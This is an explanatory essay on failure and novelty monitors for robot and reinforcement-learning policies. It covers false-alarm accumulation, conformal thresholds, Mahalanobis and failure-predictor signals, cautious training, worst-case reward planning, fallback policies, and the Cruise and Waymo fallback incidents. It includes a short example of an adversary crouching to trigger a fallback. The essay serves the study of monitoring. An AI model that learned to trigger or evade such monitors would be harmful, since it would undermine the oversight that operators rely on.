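A monitor that raises a false alarm at 1% of steps may sound accurate. But at ten steps per second, a one-minute episode has 600 steps. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

To keep false alarms to 5% of 600-step episodes, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be 1 − 0.95^(1/600), or about 0.0085% (one step in 11,700).

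Real errors tend to cluster, because neighbouring images are nearly the same, so the total grows more slowly than this. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) measured the effect with OpenVLA on simulated tasks in which the background, the camera or something else had been changed. Its monitor re-estimates the risk of failure after every action from the tenth onwards. At step 60, it put the risk above 50% in 12.5% of the runs that went on to succeed, but by then it had done so at least once in 50.7% of them. With independent errors at the same rate, that second figure would have been 99.9%.

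Even false alarms in 5% of successful episodes can be too many if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in one episode out of 100, and its monitor catches 90% of failures. In 10,000 episodes, the monitor raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so an operator who responds to an alarm finds a real problem only about 15% of the time.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor for vision-language-action models that uses a method called conformal prediction to control the false-alarm rate per episode directly. A simple version takes the monitor's highest score from each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. A new successful run then exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 5%. It doesn't matter how the errors cluster, because each run counts only once. The version in *SAFE* lets the threshold vary during the episode.

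This guarantee assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the 99 earlier ones, which is no longer true once somebody changes the poster. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) measured how often such guarantees still hold after the task changes. Limits on false alarms and missed failures held in up to 86% of runs with the paper's own monitor, VLA-TuG, and in at most 21% with the comparison monitors.

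### What a monitor can measure

Many monitors measure how far the policy's internal features z are from those it had in training. The Mahalanobis distance does this in units of the usual variation:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the mean of the training features and Σ their covariance matrix. Another option is the distance to the nearest recorded features.

Disagreement monitors compare the outputs of several networks, as in the ensembles described earlier. Training several copies of a large robot policy is expensive, so a designer may instead draw ten actions from a single policy and measure their spread. Many policies predict several future actions at a time, so a monitor can check whether each new prediction agrees with the last one. Confidence monitors use the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions.

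A failure predictor is a small network trained on recorded successes and failures. The one in *SAFE* receives the policy's internal features and outputs a score for the run so far. The table compares these signals on three models, one in two versions. Each number is the area under the ROC curve, in percent, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50 is chance.

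| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest action probability | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Consistency of successive predictions | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| Distance to nearest features (cosine) | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Failure predictor | 81.4 | 78.0 |

On familiar tasks, distance works as well as failure prediction. On new tasks, the Mahalanobis distance loses 13 points and the failure predictor only three. In one simulator, the Mahalanobis distance fell from 88.4 to 52.8, barely better than guessing. One would expect this drop if a new task puts the features far from the recorded ones whether or not the robot is succeeding. The averages combine models with different results, however. For π₀, the spread of sampled actions did slightly better on new tasks than the failure predictor. The figures for action probability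 and consistency exclude models to which those methods don't apply.

In other tests, too, no signal is best for every kind of change. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports detection scores for reinforcement learning agents. In two tests where a correlation broke, ensemble disagreement scored 0.81 and 0.91, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.91 and 0.90. When the dynamics changed, both scored 0.84, while a method that uses patterns over time scored 0.92. These tests measure whether a monitor detects the change, not whether the agent is about to fail.

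Failure predictors need recorded failures, which are hard to collect on a real robot. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids the need for them by combining a Mahalanobis distance with a measure of how consistent successive predictions are. The consistency measure responds to erratic movements, which the distance could miss if the scene looks ordinary.

### Why a poster is the hard case

The Mahalanobis distance is especially sensitive to inputs that barely varied in training. Suppose we apply it directly to the gripper's observations. In training, the position x had a standard deviation of 2, and each background input had a standard deviation of 0.01, all from sensor noise. If the gripper is ten units from the target, far outside its usual range, x contributes a distance of 5. A change of 1 in a single background input contributes 100. Dividing by the usual variation makes sense for detecting novelty,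 but it gives the most weight to the inputs that training gave the least information about, including whether they matter.

The alarm can also last as long as the poster stays on the wall, which may be months, whereas a random error in the score passes after a few steps. If the arm resumes only when the score has dropped, it won't lift another cup until someone takes the poster down or adds it to the monitor's reference data, and the next new poster will stop the arm again.

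Computing the distance using the policy's internal features can solve this problem if the policy has learned to ignore posters, because a poster then changes neither the features nor the score. But the monitor also shares the policy's blind spots. For example, if the target never moved in training, both may fail to register that it has moved.

The VLA-Scope results show how often a pure novelty alarm would stop runs that would otherwise succeed. In VLA-Scope, a classifier first checks whether the opening image and the instruction look unfamiliar. If they do, a second model estimates the risk of failure from the movements so far and the policy's internal features. Zhu and colleagues recorded 1,400 runs under seven types of change, and 751 succeeded. Their counts can be used to work out what three stopping rules would have done.

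| Rule | Failures caught | Successes interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the start looks unfamiliar | 93% | 77% |
| Stop if the risk exceeds 50% at any step from 10 to 60 | 84% | 51% |
| Stop if the risk exceeds 50% at step 60 | 71% | 13% |

Stopping at every unfamiliar start would have caught nearly all failures but also prevented 580 of the 751 successes. Estimating the risk to the task is much more selective. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the novelty rule stops the robot before it moves, whereas the other methods let it act for up to 60 steps, during which it may knock something over. The risk predictor was also trained on the same seven types of change as in the tests, although on different tasks, so its performance on other types is unknown.

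An unfamiliar background can be a real warning of failure even when it has no bearing on the task. OpenVLA, for example, lost two thirds of its successes on new backgrounds in the LIBERO-Plus benchmark. A monitor should therefore estimate whether a given policy will fail in front of a given background, though the estimate can still be wrong. In one run with a changed background, OpenVLA made small, normal-looking movements for the first 60 steps, and the predictor estimated a 42% risk of failure. The robot then hardly moved for about 110 steps and ran out of time. In another run, with changed lighting, it paused briefly while grasping, which raised the estimate to 52%, but it went on to finish the task.

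Predictions improve as evidence accumulates. In these experiments, the area under the ROC curve rose from 69% after ten actions to 85% after 60. To get earlier warnings, VLA-TuG trains on the part of each recording just before the failure, which increased early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative at the same false-alarm rate. *ReAP* (2026) estimates the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. Its model predicts the action's consequences in terms of features that distinguish success from failure. A poster in the background doesn't change the consequences of closing the gripper, so it shouldn't change the estimate unless it causes the model to predict those consequences incorrectly.

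### The CoinRun study

Novelty detection can also be too insensitive. Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), whose results Plaut summarises, tested several monitors on the CoinRun agent that runs to the right-hand wall when somebody has moved the coin. The agent could call a mentor, who then played the rest of the level. The researchers varied each monitor's threshold and plotted the average return against the share of levels in which the agent asked for help. As a baseline, the agent asked at random at the start of a level.

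Neither the ensemble nor Deep SVDD, a standard novelty detector, did better than the random baseline. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an earlier version of the study, explains that Deep SVDD encloses the features of familiar observations in the smallest possible sphere and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. A small yellow coin in a new place may hardly change that distance. A novelty detector can therefore stop a robot because of a large, irrelevant poster and still miss a small change that matters.

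Two much simpler rules did best. One asks for help when the probability of the agent's preferred action falls below a threshold. The other doesn't use the observation at all and asks with a fixed probability q at every step. The probability that the agent has asked by step t is then

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ.

With q = 0.01, this is 39% after 50 steps and 99% after 500, so the rule works as a rough timer. An agent that collects the coin quickly will probably finish before it asks, while one standing at the wall without a coin will eventually get help. The accumulation of false alarms, which is otherwise a problem, is useful here because a long episode is a sign of failure.

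Plaut points out that the timer works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, the agent would usually reach it before asking. He also calls all the methods moderately successful at best. Confidence was the weakest signal in the *SAFE* comparison, so its good result in this game doesn't show that designers should prefer it for robots.

### Learning to be cautious

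A policy can also be trained to choose a cautious action itself, without a separate monitor. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with images of handwritten digits. The agent earns a reward of 1 for choosing the right digit, 0 for a wrong digit, and always 0.25 for an eleventh action, which can be thought of as asking for help. Nobody tells the agent that this action is special. After training, the agent receives pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct. An agent that estimated the rewards with a single neural network and picked the action with the highest estimate asked for help less than 2% of the time.

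Their method trains 2,000 networks to predict the reward. It repeatedly draws N of them and improves the policy against the k that give it the lowest reward. Suppose that three quarters of the networks predict a reward of 1 for calling a boot a "3", and the rest predict 0. All of them predict 0.25 for asking for help, because that reward never varied. An agent that goes by the average prediction, 0.75, says "3". But a sample of 20 networks almost certainly includes one that predicts 0 for "3", and by that network's predictions, asking for help is better.

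With k = 1 and N = 20, the agent asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the letter pictures, but on only 2% of ordinary digits. Many of the letters it didn't ask about resemble digits, such as "o" and "s". These figures are for a policy computed separately for each picture. A single policy for all the clothing pictures asked only 29% of the time, because a network that is pessimistic about one picture may be optimistic about another.

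The method also worked in a simple driving game with more than one decision per episode. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, and the penalty for hitting one increased with speed. In the test, obstacles appeared on the road. Ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed. The cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the reward networks had generalised from collisions in the ditches to collisions on the road.

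The agent learns to be cautious only with enough data. When its networks trained on only 1% of the digits, they had not yet learned that asking for help always earns the same reward, and the agent was no more cautious than the other agents. The method also can't yet control a robot arm from images, because it assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the state, and it stores a separate entry for every state. None of the tests showed a familiar digit on an unfamiliar background. If the networks' predictions differed there, the agent would ask for help it doesn't need.

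### Planning for the worst reward function

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same kind of caution to a reward function that a person has written. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward with a weight for each type of ground, but she doesn't think of lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. The robot treats her reward w̃ as evidence about what she wants, not as a complete definition of it. The probability that her true weights are w is then

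P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ counts how much of each type of ground the robot covers in the training environment when it follows w̃, β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and Z(w) is a normalising term. Because the training environment has no lava, the lava weight is always multiplied by zero, so the evidence doesn't change that weight's probability distribution. The gripper's background weights similarly kept their starting values, but here the distribution represents the robot's uncertainty about lava, which the robot can use in planning.

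The robot draws several possible sets of reward weights and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. If crossing the lava could be worth anything from −1 to 1, and going around it reduces the reward by 0.4, the robot goes around. In simulated grid worlds, this robot reliably avoided lava, while one that took the reward literally often drove through it. It also did better in a harder version, where it received 50 raw numbers for each square instead of labels such as "grass". In that version, it did much worse if a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three known types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

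The same method can handle a false cue. In another test, the robot had two sensors that always matched in training. In the new environment, some squares registered as the target on only one sensor. Training had not shown which sensor the reward was meant to depend on, so the robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. It would avoid a harmless new carpet too, and leave the vase on the coffee counter alone. But a poster that is visible from everywhere adds the same unknown amount to every plan of equal length, so if that amount is independent of the other weights, the ranking of the plans doesn't change. A robot with this kind of caution can therefore ignore a poster that would trigger a novelty alarm, but only if it represents the poster as a separate feature, which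 a network that processes the whole image may not do.

Planning for the worst case also requires the designer to choose a reference point, which partly determines what the robot falls back on. If we define the features so that standing still always has the value zero, the robot will stand still whenever every other plan might turn out worse. With a different reference point, it may prefer another action. In preliminary tests, the robot's average behaviour in training worked best as the reference point, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

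### Learning a second way to do the task

Stopping is often the only fall-back available, because ordinary training keeps just one solution. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, trained a second one for a simulated car that turns left across oncoming traffic. The fastest solution is to accelerate and pass in front of the first oncoming car. To find an alternative, they trained another policy with an additional penalty for driving like the first:

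−α / (M + δ)

M measures how much the two policies' speeds differ, and α = 1 and δ = 0.1 are constants. The penalty is 10 if the policies drive identically, twice the penalty for a collision. It shrinks to about 0.7 at M = 1.4. The second policy learned to slow down and pass between the oncoming cars.

The researchers then simulated greater uncertainty about the first oncoming car's position by enlarging its collision zone by 50%. The fast policy's return fell sharply, while the slower policy's was unaffected. The test favored the slower policy because the change affected only the car that this policy lets pass. The researchers left the question of when to switch policies to future work, so the experiment provides a fallback without a monitor.

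A second policy helps with irrelevant inputs only if it doesn't react to them the same way. Two policies that reach for the cup along different paths but process the same camera image may both fail in front of the poster. The poster would not affect a fallback that uses only the joint angles and a sensor in the gripper, although this fallback would probably be slower.

A policy can also learn to return to familiar situations. Jiang, Yao and Tan, in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add noise to recorded states and train a network to choose actions that lead from the altered state to the next recorded one. The policy then learns to imitate this network. This works for a walking robot that somebody has pushed, because the robot can recover its usual posture. It doesn't help with the poster, because the arm can't bring the old one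 back by moving.

### Is the fall-back safe?

The theory of falling back usually assumes that a safe option exists. Plaut describes a result by Liaw and Plaut (2026) about an agent that has no mentor. At each step, the agent either follows its trained policy, which may go very badly in an unfamiliar state, or abstains and receives a reward of 0. It knows how far each state is from its training data, and the policy's reward can change by at most L per unit of that distance. For example, if the reward in familiar states is 1 and L is 0.5, the policy is certain to earn more than 0 at any distance below 2. The agent cautiously tries its policy in states near its training data and abstains in distant ones. If the states are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average loss compared with the best possible choices shrinks to zero.

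A poster that changes many inputs is far away in this sense, so the agent may abstain for a very long time in front of it. The more serious problem is the assumption that abstaining always earns 0. A robot arm that stops over an empty table loses only time, but stopping may cause an accident if the arm is holding a pan over a flame or if a walking robot is in mid-stride. The fall-back must also start early enough. In an earlier CoinRun experiment, reported in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), the agent called for help when it predicted a catastrophe. Calling for help was useless once the agent had jumped towards lava, because no action in mid-air could save it.

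A driverless car's fallback can itself cause harm. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began pulling over to the side of the road, a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer, and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to seven miles per hour. Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over after a side impact can make sense because it clears the lane, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

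The pedestrian under the car was a relevant observation, so the car's mistake was different from reacting to an irrelevant one. It shows that a fall-back that has to choose between stopping and moving needs to know what has happened, and may depend on the same perception that just failed. Such a fall-back is also a policy, trained or tested on its own set of situations, and it takes over in the situations least likely to be in that set. Some monitors try to provide the missing information. VLA-TuG, for example, also predicts how the robot will fail, so that the designer can provide a different response for each type of failure. On new tasks, its top three guesses included the right type up to 44% more often than those of a baseline that always guessed the most common types. But a wrong guess could trigger the wrong response, as it did in the Cruise car.

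An opponent can also exploit the fall-back. Suppose the simulated runner from the adversarial games switched to its masked version, which can't see the blocker, whenever the blocker's posture looked strange. It would then almost always beat a blocker that stayed on the ground. But a blocker could crouch oddly to trigger the switch and then stand up and tackle, which usually defeats the masked runner. A rule that soon returns control to the ordinary policy would limit the damage, though the blocker could crouch again.

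A fall-back that is safe for one machine may not work for a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and put out many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the responses were delayed.

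Suppose each of the 500 cars in a fleet sends one request for help an hour, and each takes a person 30 seconds to answer. Answering them keeps about four people busy. If a power cut makes every car send a request every two minutes, the fleet needs 125 people. The earlier calculation of false alarms treated each robot separately, but robots that run the same software in the same city will often raise the alarm together. A dark traffic light is a good reason to request help, but if the city hung decorations over every street on the same day, cars with a novelty monitor could cause the same backlog even though none of them needed help.
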